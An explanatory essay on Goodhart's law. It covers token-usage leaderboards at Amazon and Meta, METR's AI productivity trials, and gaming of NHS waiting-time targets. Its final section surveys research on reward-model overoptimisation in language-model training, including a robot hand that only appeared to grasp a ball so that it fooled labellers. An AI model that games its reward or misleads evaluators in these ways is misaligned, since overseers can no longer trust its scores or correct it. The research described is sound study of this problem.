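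Amazon shut KiroRank down on 29 May (Lichtenberg, 2026, *‘We may be flying blind’*). Amazon officially announced that KiroRank had succeeded, since employees had taken up AI, but staff who spoke to 404 Media suspected that the reasons were cheating and cost. Meta's ranking had disappeared in April, two days after the news site The Information reported on it. Meta told Munis that the employee had removed it without being asked.

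Both companies have confirmed that the rankings existed. The evidence of padding comes mostly from anonymous employees, although Dave Treadwell, an Amazon senior vice-president, told staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI." Nobody has published an estimate of how much of the usage was waste.

Uber then used up its 2026 AI budget in four months, according to Fortune (2026). *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Meta, Uber and AT&T had reversed course by mid-June and were capping employees' use. A cap limits spending, but the company is still measuring only consumption. A developer who stops a useful job to stay under the limit looks as thrifty as one who stops a useless job. Amazon instead began counting "normalised deployments", which Tech Wire Asia (2026) describes as AI-assisted code that reaches production. Not all companies had dropped token targets. In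 China, the same article reports, Kunlun Tech announced in February that it would evaluate engineers on the tokens they consumed, while Tencent has been halving its quotas since June.

### The case for counting use

Tokens are an input, like fuel or hours. Productivity is output divided by input, so an engineer who uses twice as many tokens to produce the same software is half as productive per token. The Microsoft engineer's slow queries raised the token count and reduced the work done. Even without gaming, an agent stuck in a loop can use as many tokens as one solving a hard problem.

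In a memo to Amazon's software engineers, published by Terkowitz (2026) in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, their leaders call token and adoption counts "deeply flawed" and warn against using them as targets. The leaders still defend the counts because long-term results arrive late and are hard to separate from other trends, while the counts are available now and, they write, "correlate well with the outputs that matter". They attribute this correlation partly to the teams that have embraced AI most also delivering more. Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, called Amazon's token race unhealthy but told Roytburg that most people won't change how they work without an incentive.

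*Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (Tilo, 2026) also summarises the memo's advice on reading the numbers. Managers should look at teams at the 10th percentile of AI adoption to learn why they get little from AI, and at those at the 90th to check whether heavy use brings matching gains in delivery. If the tools don't work for an engineer, the engineer should report that as a finding, and managers should not treat it as a failing.

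The correlation is the weak point in this argument, and the memo as published gives no figure for it. Busy teams may use more of everything, and a very productive engineer has more work to hand to an agent. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, said that his best engineer spends the equivalent of a salary on tokens and is "5x to 10x more productive", but that doesn't show which caused the other. A correlation observed while people use AI to get work done may also disappear once they use it to climb a ranking, which is Goodhart's original point. In June Amazon told Lichtenberg that it discouraged using tokens to measure developers' productivity, but in the October memo it considers the metrics appropriate, if used with care, when engineers think about their careers.

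Counting AI use makes most sense at the low end, where it separates people who have never tried the tools from people who have. Amazon's goal of having more than 80% of its developers use AI each week gives heavy users no reason to use more tokens. A developer could count toward it with one pointless prompt a week, but that prompt would cost almost nothing.

In 2025, Shopify built the earliest token leaderboard that Gergely knows of, and the company seems to have avoided the worst problems. Its head of engineering, Farhan Thawar, asks the heaviest users what they are doing, so anyone padding their total would have to explain it. Software cuts off a person's access when their spending jumps within a day, which has caught runaway agents and exposed bugs. The company later renamed the leaderboard a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition. This is Thawar's own account. Shopify was also encouraging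 developers to experiment at a time when the tools were weaker and many developers needed a push.

A long-serving Meta engineer suggested to Gergely that the company wanted the usage itself, because records of engineers working with AI could help train its next coding model. If so, token use was close to the company's actual goal, and the ranking succeeded. But this is one person's guess, and it fits poorly with Meta's statement that an employee built the ranking independently.

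Counting what AI tools produce, rather than the tokens they use, can still overstate the gain. Lopopolo (2026), in *A 50-year-old economics law*, cites a working paper on more than 100,000 developers in which coding agents led to a 741% increase in lines of code and a 20% rise in software releases. That is about seven times as much code per release. A manager who counted lines would have seen an eightfold gain, though the releases may have been bigger or better.

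### Timing the same kind of task with and without AI

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure AI's effect on productivity directly. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), it recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their large open-source projects for an average of five years. Each listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided, for each task, whether AI was allowed. The developers did 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, and recorded their time, including time spent on changes that reviewers requested. METR paid them $150 an hour.

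Earlier field studies counted lines of code or completed tasks. AI can raise both without any more work getting done, for instance if a developer splits one task into several, which is how Orange's tickets multiplied. In METR's trial, the developers defined each task before the coin flip, so splitting could not favour either side.

The quantity that METR estimated was

change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI disallowed) − 1

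It came out at +19%, after a correction for the AI-allowed tasks having been slightly harder. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the different expectations and the result compare like this:

| | Minutes with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | 62 |
| Forecast by economists | 61 |
| Developers' forecast beforehand | 76 |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 80 |
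| Measured | 119 |

The developers supplied both the recorded times and the mistaken estimate. They could judge tasks well enough, since their forecasts of how long each would take correlated with the actual times at about 0.6. But they misjudged the difference AI made, perhaps because nobody does the same task both with and without it. They had no evident reason to overstate the tools' benefits, so this was an honest error. An employer who asks staff whether AI saves them time may get the same error from everyone.

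Counting code would have misled an employer too. Developers produced 47% more lines of code for each hour the work was forecast to take when AI was allowed, although those tasks took longer. Some of the extra code may reflect developers taking on more than the original task required. Screen recordings showed that with AI allowed, they spent less time writing code and searching for information, and more time prompting the AI, waiting for it and checking its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions.

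The slowdown was measured in early 2025, when the participants mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are now several generations old. Becker and colleagues warned against generalising to other settings or later models. The AI had less to add because these developers knew their projects unusually well and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who between them worked on more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, reported these estimates:

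| | Change in time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later estimates point to a speed-up, though neither interval excludes zero. METR considers them very weak evidence of the size of the speed-up, and probably too low, because the trial was losing the people and tasks that AI helped most. More developers refused to take part because they would have to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but two with AI. METR had also cut pay to $50 an hour, which probably made it easier to refuse.

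Suppose a developer has eight tasks that each take five hours with or without AI, and two that each take 20 hours by hand but two hours with AI. AI cuts the total from 80 hours to 44, a saving of 45%. If the developer submits only the eight ordinary tasks, the trial will find no saving. Randomisation cannot correct for this, because it applies only to tasks that were submitted. The trial's data omitted the tasks developers held back, much as the café's records omitted the customers who left.

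Task times had also become harder to measure reliably. Developers often worked on something else while an agent ran, so they had trouble saying how long a task had taken. Some also chose different kinds of task once they had agents, and for those tasks the time saved may not match the value gained. A May survey by METR (2026) therefore asked about speed and value separately, although METR regards surveys as a flawed complement to other evidence because people struggle to answer complicated quantitative questions accurately.

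METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on 30 November, removes the choice of task. All participants get eight hours of active working time to speed up the same model-training script. They are randomly assigned either Anthropic's Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, so nobody has to work without AI. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This figure compares two models on one task and does not show how much faster either group was than people working without AI.

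## The four-hour target in English emergency departments

Neither Amazon nor Meta has published figures showing whether its token ranking did more good than harm. English hospitals have had a waiting-time target for more than twenty years, and they record which patients die, so economists could check how the target affected patients.

The target applies to accident and emergency departments (A&E), which treat anyone who turns up. The goal is for patients to get the right care before a delay harms them. The proxy is the share of patients who leave the department within four hours of arriving, whether for a hospital bed, another service or home. A patient who sees a doctor after ten minutes still counts as a failure if they then wait five hours for a bed. The proxy also doesn't measure whether the care was right, so a patient sent home after three hours and 59 minutes with the wrong diagnosis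 counts as a success.

From 2001 the government published yearly "star ratings", which combined about 50 measures into a single score for each hospital trust (the body that runs one or more hospitals). A few key targets, including waiting times, mattered most. *What's measured is what matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) calls the system "targets and terror". Managers of low-scoring trusts faced public shaming and a greater risk of dismissal, while high-scoring trusts earned more freedom from inspection. The share of patients for whom departments had to meet the four-hour limit rose every year and reached 98% in the middle of the decade. In 2010 the government lowered it to 95%, which is still the formal standard.

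Hospitals reported that the share of patients spending more than four hours in A&E fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% between April and June 2004, even though more people were coming. Officially, 96% of patients were out within four hours in 2004/05, but only 77% of patients in a national survey said they had been that quick. Some of them may have misjudged the time. Still, the survey figure had been 69% two years earlier, and if patients misjudge time in much the same way every year, the rise reflects a real improvement, though a smaller one than hospitals reported.

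### How hospitals met the target

Bevan and Hood list five responses in A&E that they class as gaming. Departures peaked at the four-hour mark. Hospitals drafted in extra staff and cancelled planned operations during the period in which the government measured performance. Some kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until they were confident they could deal with them within four hours, because the wait was timed only from when a patient entered. To meet a separate target that emergency patients get a bed within 12 hours, hospitals put trolleys in hallways and classified them as beds.

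These practices did not all harm patients. Extra staff probably helped the people who came in that week, although the improvement would have ended when the staff left. Renaming a trolley made no difference to the patient on it. Cancelling operations moved the delay to patients whom the A&E figure did not cover. Holding ambulances outside was the most dangerous practice, because a waiting ambulance can't answer another call. Bevan and Hood cite a newspaper report of a teenager's death after a two-hour ambulance delay.

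It is hard to establish how common these practices were. Nobody systematically audited the data, much of which came from the trusts under assessment, so the evidence comes from inspections, inquiries and surveys of doctors. In the studies that Bevan and Hood cite, between 7% and 33% of organisations had gamed a target. The lowest figure comes from spot checks on waiting lists at 41 trusts, where auditors found deliberate misreporting at three but errors in at least one indicator at 19. Wrong figures were therefore much more often mistakes, or at least not provably deliberate. Bevan and Hood conclude that nobody knows how much of the reported improvement was genuine.

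### Spikes at four hours and at eight minutes

The peak in departures at four hours is an example of *bunching*, a pile-up of cases on the favourable side of a threshold. There is no medical reason for departures to peak at 240 minutes, so without a target their number should change smoothly from one minute to the next.

From 1996, ambulance services also had a target of reaching 75% of "category A" calls, those that may be immediately life-threatening, within eight minutes. Before star ratings, some ambulance trusts managed only 40%. After the target began to count towards the ratings in 2002–03, even the worst reached nearly 70%. The other UK countries had the same target but no star ratings, and *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) reports that only England met it.

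Some of England's reported success existed only in the records. In a third of ambulance trusts, inspectors found evidence that somebody had "corrected" response times to under eight minutes. In accurate data, the number of responses falls unevenly from one minute to the next. The corrected data had a spike at eight minutes, which strongly suggests that somebody had reclassified responses that took between eight and nine minutes. Trusts also disagreed about when the clock started and which calls belonged in category A. The share of emergency calls in that category ranged from under 10% to over 50%. Critics alleged that some trusts had moved ambulance depots from the countryside to towns, which would help them reach more patients within eight minutes but make rural patients wait longer.

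The spike at four hours is harder to interpret than the ambulance spike at eight minutes. An ambulance crew can't do much about the last 30 seconds of a journey, but a clerk can easily change 8:20 to 7:59 afterwards. In A&E, staff can see that a patient has been there for three and a half hours, and can chase a blood test or find a bed. The four-hour spike is good evidence that the target changed what somebody did, but it could come from faster care, a hasty discharge or a false entry. Researchers have to look at what happened to the patients to tell these apart.

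### Estimating the effect on deaths

Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, used the spike to estimate what the target did. The target applied across England, so they could not compare English hospitals with and without it. Instead, they used the waits of patients well away from the four-hour mark to infer what the distribution near it would have looked like without the target. The following numbers are invented to illustrate the idea.

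| Time in A&E | Patients expected without a target | Patients observed |
|---|---|---|
| 3:00 to 3:30 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 3:30 to 4:00 | 8,000 | 15,000 |
| 4:00 to 4:30 | 6,000 | 1,500 |
| 4:30 to 5:00 | 4,000 | 1,500 |
| 5:00 to 5:30 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

In the half-hour before the limit, 7,000 more patients leave than expected, and 7,000 fewer leave in the hour after it. The target apparently caused these patients to leave earlier. If everyone leaves in the middle of their half-hour, the average stay of the 18,000 people who leave between 3.5 and 5 hours after arrival falls by about 16 minutes.

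The target's effect on deaths is estimated by comparing actual deaths with the number expected for the same mix of patients without the target. Comparing patients who left just before four hours with those who left just after would be misleading, because the target changed who was in each group. The 15,000 people in the crowded half-hour consist of 8,000 who would have left then anyway and 7,000 who would have stayed longer. If 2% of the first group and 3% of the second would normally die within 30 days, the expected number of deaths is 160 plus 210, or 370. If only 318 people die, the estimated effect of the target is a 14% reduction in mortality.

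Gruber and colleagues found that the target cut the time affected patients spent in A&E by 21 minutes and their 30-day mortality by 14%. It also distorted medical decisions. Doctors gave more intensive treatment and admitted more patients to hospital, which raised costs. Gruber and colleagues still judged the reduction in deaths to be cost-effective. By comparing patients of different severity and hospitals at different levels of crowding, they concluded that shorter waits, rather than additional admissions, probably saved the lives.

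False entries could not produce this result. If a clerk writes 3:59 for a patient who left at 4:20, the patient's risk of death doesn't change, and the number of deaths still matches the prediction. Selection is a bigger concern, because staff under time pressure might hurry the patients who are easiest to move, and these may be healthier than others who would have stayed past four hours. In the invented example, if the 7,000 had a normal death rate of 2.25% instead of 3%, the expected number of deaths would be about 318, and the effect would disappear. Researchers can test for selection by checking whether traits that the target can't change, such as age, show the same gap between prediction and observation, but they can't check traits that nobody recorded.

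The method also assumes that the target didn't affect patients whose waits were far from four hours. If nurses left someone who had been there for one hour to treat someone who had been there for 3 hours 50 minutes, the estimate would miss the harm to the first patient, and that harm would also distort the baseline. A 14% fall in deaths is also large for a 21-minute cut in waits, though a few very sick patients may have been treated much sooner than the average suggests. Even with these doubts, this is much stronger evidence about patients than a spike in waiting times or a list of tricks, because hospitals can't easily relabel deaths.

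The evidence on another NHS target suggests that it harmed patients. A major hospital met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target did not cover. According to Bevan and Hood, 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result, and this is probably an undercount. Hospitals changed how they treated people to meet both targets. The eye patients needed the follow-up appointments to protect their sight, whereas in A&E, getting patients out sooner seems to have helped them often enough to outweigh the distortions. Evidence that hospitals gamed or met a target is therefore not enough to show whether the target is worth having.

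### Performance in 2025 and 2026

The NHS last met the 95% standard over a full year in 2013–14. *Managing the flow of patients through hospital from A&E* (2026), by the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, puts the share within four hours at 70.8% in 2022–23, the lowest year, and 74.9% in 2025–26. The government has kept the 95% standard but has set lower interim targets since 2023. The March 2026 target was 78%, and hospitals reached 77.1%. The current planning framework sets an objective of 82%, according to the Nuffield Trust's *A&E waiting times*, and the NHS aims for a yearly average of 85% by 2028–29.

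Most of the interim targets apply only to March, although performance is usually worse in winter. A one-month target gives hospitals a reason to concentrate their efforts on that month, as they did during the measurement periods of the early 2000s. The National Audit Office does not report that hospitals have done this for the March targets.

The national figure also combines major departments, which take the most serious cases, with units for minor injuries. In 2025–26, major departments dealt with 60.9% of patients within four hours, while minor units managed about 97%. The minor units' share of all visits grew from 34% in 2022–23 to 37% in 2025–26. If the mix of visits had stayed the same and each type of unit had performed as it did in 2025–26, the national figure would have been about 73.9% instead of 74.9%. Roughly a quarter of the improvement since the low point may therefore come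 from the larger share of visits to minor units rather than from departments getting faster. That estimate is too high if minor units took quick cases away from major departments, because losing those cases would have made the major departments look slower.

Hospitals miss the target most often for patients who need a bed. In October 2025, according to NHS England (2025), 60.6% of patients at major and single-specialty departments left within four hours, but only 30.0% of those admitted to hospital did. The cause is often outside A&E. Hospital beds were 92% full in 2025–26, and in April 2026 patients well enough to leave accounted for 14.7% of all days spent in a bed. The number of hospital doctors rose by 34% between 2021 and 2025 without a matching improvement in waits. An A&E manager who can't free a bed on a ward has few honest ways to meet the target for these patients.

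The monthly total of visits that end within four hours can rise without the service getting better. NHS England (2026) counted 1,875,001 such visits in July 2026. But longer visits have also increased, from five million in 2021–22 to seven million in 2025–26, as attendance has grown.

Once a patient has waited more than four hours, the target gives a hospital no further reason to hurry. A hospital with one free bed improves its figure by giving it to someone who has waited 3 hours 50 minutes rather than someone who has waited 11 hours. About 10% of patients at major and single-specialty departments waited 12 hours or more in 2025–26, compared with around 3% before the pandemic. The Royal College of Emergency Medicine's *'It's a political failure'* (2025) reports that 164,880 patients, or one in nine, waited that long at major departments in October 2025, and calls for the NHS to concentrate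 on the longest waits. People who wait at least 12 hours are twice as likely to die within 30 days as those who wait two hours, according to an Office for National Statistics analysis cited by the National Audit Office. This is a correlation, and people waiting for a bed tend to be sicker.

In 2025 the NHS set its first numerical target for these waits, a maximum of 10%. It met the target in 2025–26, when the share was about three times the pre-pandemic level. It is unclear whether the mortality finding still applies, because Gruber and colleagues studied a policy with strong incentives to meet the four-hour limit, and major departments now exceed it for about four patients in ten.

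### Patients in corridors

The target has never measured where people wait, so a patient in a corridor counts towards the four-hour share in the same way as a patient in a cubicle. Inspectors described beds in hallways in 2002, but the NHS did not measure corridor care nationally until May 2026. The National Audit Office reports that on an average day that month, 2,241 patients were waiting in A&E corridors and another 669 in ward corridors. The charity Age UK estimates that people over 65 make up more than 60% of cases.

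The Department of Health and Social Care's *Health Secretary sets plan for NHS to eradicate corridor care* (2026), published on 6 December, reports an average of 2,718 episodes a day of corridor care lasting more than 45 minutes in emergency departments in October. Almost a fifth of trusts reported none, while 19 trusts accounted for nearly 43% of the total. The rise since May could reflect busier hospitals, better recording or a difference in what the May and October figures count.

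Corridor care is becoming a target itself. The government has published a league table of trusts and will make the number of cases a key measure of hospital performance from April 2027. It wants 40 trusts to reach zero in their emergency departments by March 2027, 72 by March 2028 and all trusts, wards included, by December 2028. A trust can reach zero by freeing beds, by leaving patients in ambulances or by relabelling its corridors. If cases are still counted only from 45 minutes, a large number of patients moved at 44 minutes would be one warning sign, though it would not show whether they had gone to a proper bed.

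## Training a language model against a learned score

Developers want a language model to give answers that people would judge to be good, but they can train it on a proxy, the score from a reward model trained to predict those judgements. Hospital managers had to work out how to meet the four-hour target, whereas the training procedure reinforces whatever happens to score well, so nobody has to think of a trick. Developers can increase the optimisation pressure in measured steps, which lets researchers plot how the score diverges from people's judgements.

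### From comparisons to a score

To train a reward model, a developer has a language model write two answers to the same prompt and asks a person which is better. The reward model is usually a language model too, altered so that it puts out one number for an answer instead of text. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, give the formula, the Bradley–Terry model, that turns two such numbers into a prediction:

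probability that people prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

When two responses have equal scores, the predicted chance that a person prefers either one is 50%. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a lead of three points raises it to 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible.

The learned score is a rough guide, partly because people disagree. Annotators typically agree with each other only 60% to 75% of the time, according to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023). Eisenstein and colleagues trained reward models for summaries and chat, with up to 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). These models picked the answer people had preferred in 66% to 71% of new pairs.

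The simplest way to use a reward model is *best-of-n* selection, in which the language model writes n answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. This leaves the language model unchanged. In *reinforcement learning*, the language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Repeating this thousands of times changes how the language model writes.

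Both methods move the output away from what the starting model would have produced. Researchers measure the distance as *KL divergence* (for Kullback and Leibler):

KL divergence = sum over all possible answers of [new probability × ln(new probability ÷ old probability)]

Suppose a model answers a question "yes" or "no" equally often, and after training it answers "yes" 90% of the time. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9 ÷ 0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 ÷ 0.5), or about 0.37. It is zero if nothing has changed, and large if the trained model often gives answers that the starting model would almost never have given. For best-of-n, the divergence depends only on n and is ln n − (n − 1) ÷ n, which is 1.4 for ten answers, 5.9 for a thousand and 10.0 for 60,000.

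### A gold model in place of people

Checking every stage of training against human opinion would take a huge number of judgements, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI used a model in place of people. Their "gold" reward model, with 6 billion parameters, defined what counted as a good answer. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. The researchers kept a tenth of the labels for testing and used the rest to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and measured the gold score as optimisation progressed.

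The proxy score kept rising. The gold score rose with it at first, then peaked and fell, under both best-of-n and reinforcement learning.

One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The table shows which answer had the highest proxy score as the number of candidates grew.

| Candidates | Chosen answer, in brief | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
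| 30 | Something for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Scores on single prompts are erratic, and the smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many prompts. The last row also shows that the gold model's scores can be wrong, since it rated the pothole answer above the sponge answer.

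Gao and colleagues fitted a curve for each method:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × ln d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, and the gold score is set so that the starting model averages zero. A larger α means a faster initial gain, and a larger β means an earlier and steeper decline. The researchers found both forms by trial and error. They chose the first after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The second form cannot hold at the very start of training, because its slope there is infinite.

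The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α ÷ 2β, where its height is α² ÷ 4β. The fitted values of α and β appear only as points on graphs, so the following example uses invented ones, α = 1 and β = 0.25. The real proxy scores rose in roughly a straight line, so the example also assumes a constant rise of 1.2 for each unit of d.

| Answers to choose from | KL divergence | d | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
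| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 1.42 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 2.40 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 2.92 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 3.80 | 0.66 |

Choosing from ten answers already achieves 83% of the possible gain. Someone who watched only the proxy score would continue to 60,000 answers and end with a gold score a third below its peak.

For reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at d = e^(α ÷ β − 1). If α is 0.5 and β is 0.2, the peak is at a d of about 4.5, or a KL divergence of about 20. In the experiments, reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to raise the gold score and to lower it again. Comparing the KL divergence of two methods therefore can't show which one applies more optimization pressure.

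Gao and colleagues attribute the shortfall mainly to two of the four kinds of Goodhart effect. The first is the regressional effect, in which part of any high score is luck, as in the hiring test. It accounts for the difference between the initial slopes of 1.2 and 1 in the table, but by itself it would never make the gold score fall. The β term does make it fall, and they attribute that term mostly to the extremal effect. Optimisation produces answers unlike any in the proxy's training data, and the proxy's scores for them are unreliable. With 60,000 answers, the proxy in the example overstates quality by 3.1 points, of which 0.6 is regressional and 2.5 extremal.

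Larger proxies and more comparisons both reduced the problem. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, even large proxies did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped, but repeating the same ones four times did not. When the language model being trained had 6 billion parameters instead of 1.2 billion, it gained less from optimisation because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

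A synthetic gold standard can't show how far any reward model is from what people want. In a real system, errors in the labels add to the errors of the proxy. Gao and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a robotic hand trained on human feedback only appeared to grasp a ball, because the labellers could not tell the difference. The gold model and the proxies also shared GPT-3's architecture, which may make the gold model easier for a proxy to imitate than people are. None of the models was capable enough to manipulate its reward model deliberately. The shape of the curves may well carry over to human judgements, but the position of the peak doesn't show where a commercial developer should stop optimising.

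### How large the errors can get

Whether more selection helps depends strongly on how often the proxy makes very large errors. Errors have a *thin* tail if huge ones almost never occur, as with the bell curve, and a *heavy* tail if huge ones are only uncommon, as with gains and losses on financial markets.

Suppose half of all answers are good, with a quality of 1, and half are bad, with a quality of 0. The proxy score is quality plus an error that is independent of quality. To score above 10, a good answer needs an error above 9 and a bad answer needs one above 10. If errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, an error above 9 is about 15,000 times as likely as one above 10, so nearly every answer that scores above 10 is good. If instead the chance of an error above x is 1 ÷ x², for any x of at least 1, an error above 9 is only 1.23 times as likely as one above 10, and 55%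 of the answers that score above 10 are good.

| Score required | Share good, thin-tailed errors | Share good, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| Above 2 | 87% | 80% |
| Above 3 | 94% | 69% |
| Above 10 | over 99.9% | 55% |
| Above 100 | over 99.9% | 50.5% |

When a score's errors are heavy-tailed, requiring a modestly high score helps, but requiring a very high one does hardly better than picking at random. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this happens whenever the errors are independent of the goal and have a sufficiently heavier tail than it does.

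El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish a *weak* Goodhart effect, in which further optimisation is useless, from a *strong* one, in which it is harmful. In the strong case, higher scores among the top candidates go with lower quality. This can happen when errors are heavy-tailed, because they can exceed a higher threshold by a larger average margin. Suppose a bad answer's score is just its error, a good answer's score is its error plus 1, and errors above 10 average 20 while errors above 9 average 18. Among answers that score above 10, the bad ones average 20 and the good ones 19, so ranking them by score favours the bad ones.

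A high correlation between proxy and goal doesn't guarantee that the candidates with the highest scores are good. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that if errors have a heavy tail, a proxy that correlates with the goal at 0.9 can safely pick out only about the top half of the candidates. At 0.99 it can pick out the top 14%, and picking out the top 1% takes a correlation of 0.99995. The hiring test's errors followed a bell curve, so choosing the top scorer from a thousand applicants worked even though the test correlated with skill at only 0.71. A proxy also works very well if the goal has a heavier tail than the errors, since an extreme score then probably reflects extreme quality.

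A heavy tail in the reward model's errors can also defeat a limit on KL divergence, the standard safeguard in reinforcement learning. Suppose that one in a million of the starting model's answers is worthless but the reward model scores it 10,000 points too high. If training makes such answers one in a thousand, the average score rises by about 10 points, even though the other 999 answers are no better than before. The KL divergence rises by only 0.006, about a thirtieth of the increase from picking the better of two answers.

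Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two publicly available reward models and mostly found scores consistent with thin ones. They also ran a targeted search for wildly overrated text and found none that a model could exploit at a low KL divergence, though they could not search every possible text. Their theorems imply that if errors have thin tails and are independent of quality, the gold score should never have fallen in OpenAI's experiment, yet it did.

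Their explanation is that the errors depend on quality. Suppose a reward model judges excellent and terrible answers accurately but makes large errors about mediocre ones. The highest scores then go to overrated mediocre answers, even if the errors have thin tails. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, analyse two kinds of dependence. If goal and error jointly follow a bell curve and the goal varies more than the error, optimising the proxy keeps improving the goal, though the correlation among top scorers falls to zero. They call this case benign. In their other case, low quality goes with large, heavy-tailed errors, and optimisation drives the goal to its minimum. A lighter tail makes the goal fall faster in this case, the reverse of what one would expect if the errors were independent. Predicting the effect of optimisation therefore requires knowing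 which answers the proxy overrates as well as how heavy the tail is.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can locate in advance the point at which optimisation becomes harmful, so developers of general-purpose AI need a principled limit on it. OpenAI's fitted curves are a partial counterexample, since they predicted results well beyond the data used to fit them. But Gao and colleagues could fit the curves only because they could check the gold score at any time. A developer whose goal is human approval has to pay people for each measurement, and for some goals nobody can supply one.

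### Remedies inside training

The most direct remedy is to stop training when the model's actual quality peaks. Finding that point requires a second measure that training does not optimise, which is why the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends checking the final system against held-out human judgements.

Developers also commonly subtract from the reward a penalty that grows with the KL divergence. In OpenAI's experiments, this helped little more than stopping training early. At a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but didn't change the gold score. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. Coste and colleagues repeated the experiment with publicly available models and found that a penalty alone could prevent the decline, but only if it was so strong that it noticeably reduced the final quality.

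*Ensembles*, groups of reward models that score the same answer, worked better. Suppose five reward models each give a sound answer 2.5 points, but give a flawed one 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 6.0. The flawed answer has the higher average, 2.8 to 2.5, because one model badly overrates it, but comparing the lowest scores favours the sound answer, 2.5 to 1.9. Subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the average has a similar effect. Coste and colleagues flipped a quarter of the training labels to imitate human disagreement and then selected from up to 12,500 answers. Quality still declined with plain averaging, but both cautious rules prevented this. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules also required a KL penalty, but it could be one-twentieth as strong as the penalty needed without them, and it did not noticeably reduce quality.

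Ensembles did less well when Eisenstein and colleagues trained them on human preferences. For each task and model size, they built 25 reward models that differed only in their random seeds, five from each of five *pretraining* runs (the first, general stage of training). All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary answers. But when two models from different pretraining runs picked the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time. Combining models from different runs worked better than combining models from the same run, and both worked better than a single model. Some faults persisted in every ensemble. Summaries became too short when the reward was for factual accuracy and too long when it was for quality, and chat answers became formulaic in layout. All the members overrated the same things, so even the lowest score among them was too high. *Theoretical Limits of Language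 Model Alignment* (2026) proves that ensembling cancels independent errors but keeps any bias the members share.

More comparisons help, but with rapidly diminishing returns. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score they reached grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, though a plain logarithm fits almost as well. On their curve, going from 150,000 comparisons to 300,000 adds about three quarters as much as going from 600 to 1,200, but takes 250 times as many new labels. Their theory implies that the KL divergence a developer can usefully allow also grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. They have not yet tested this with human preferences or by training a language model.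 Their experiments selected and reweighted answers the model had already written.

New comparisons may help more than additional comparisons of older answers, because people can judge the unusual answers that training has begun to produce. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting a run into k stages, with a new reward model for each, would raise the final gold score by β × d × ln k. This assumes that α and β stay the same from stage to stage, which they did not test. Splitting the run would reduce only the extremal part of the shortfall.

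The problem also occurs without a reward model. Some methods train the language model directly on people's comparisons, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve OpenAI found for reinforcement learning fits these methods too, with the language model GPT-4 judging quality. Correcting for excessive length did not prevent the decline in quality.

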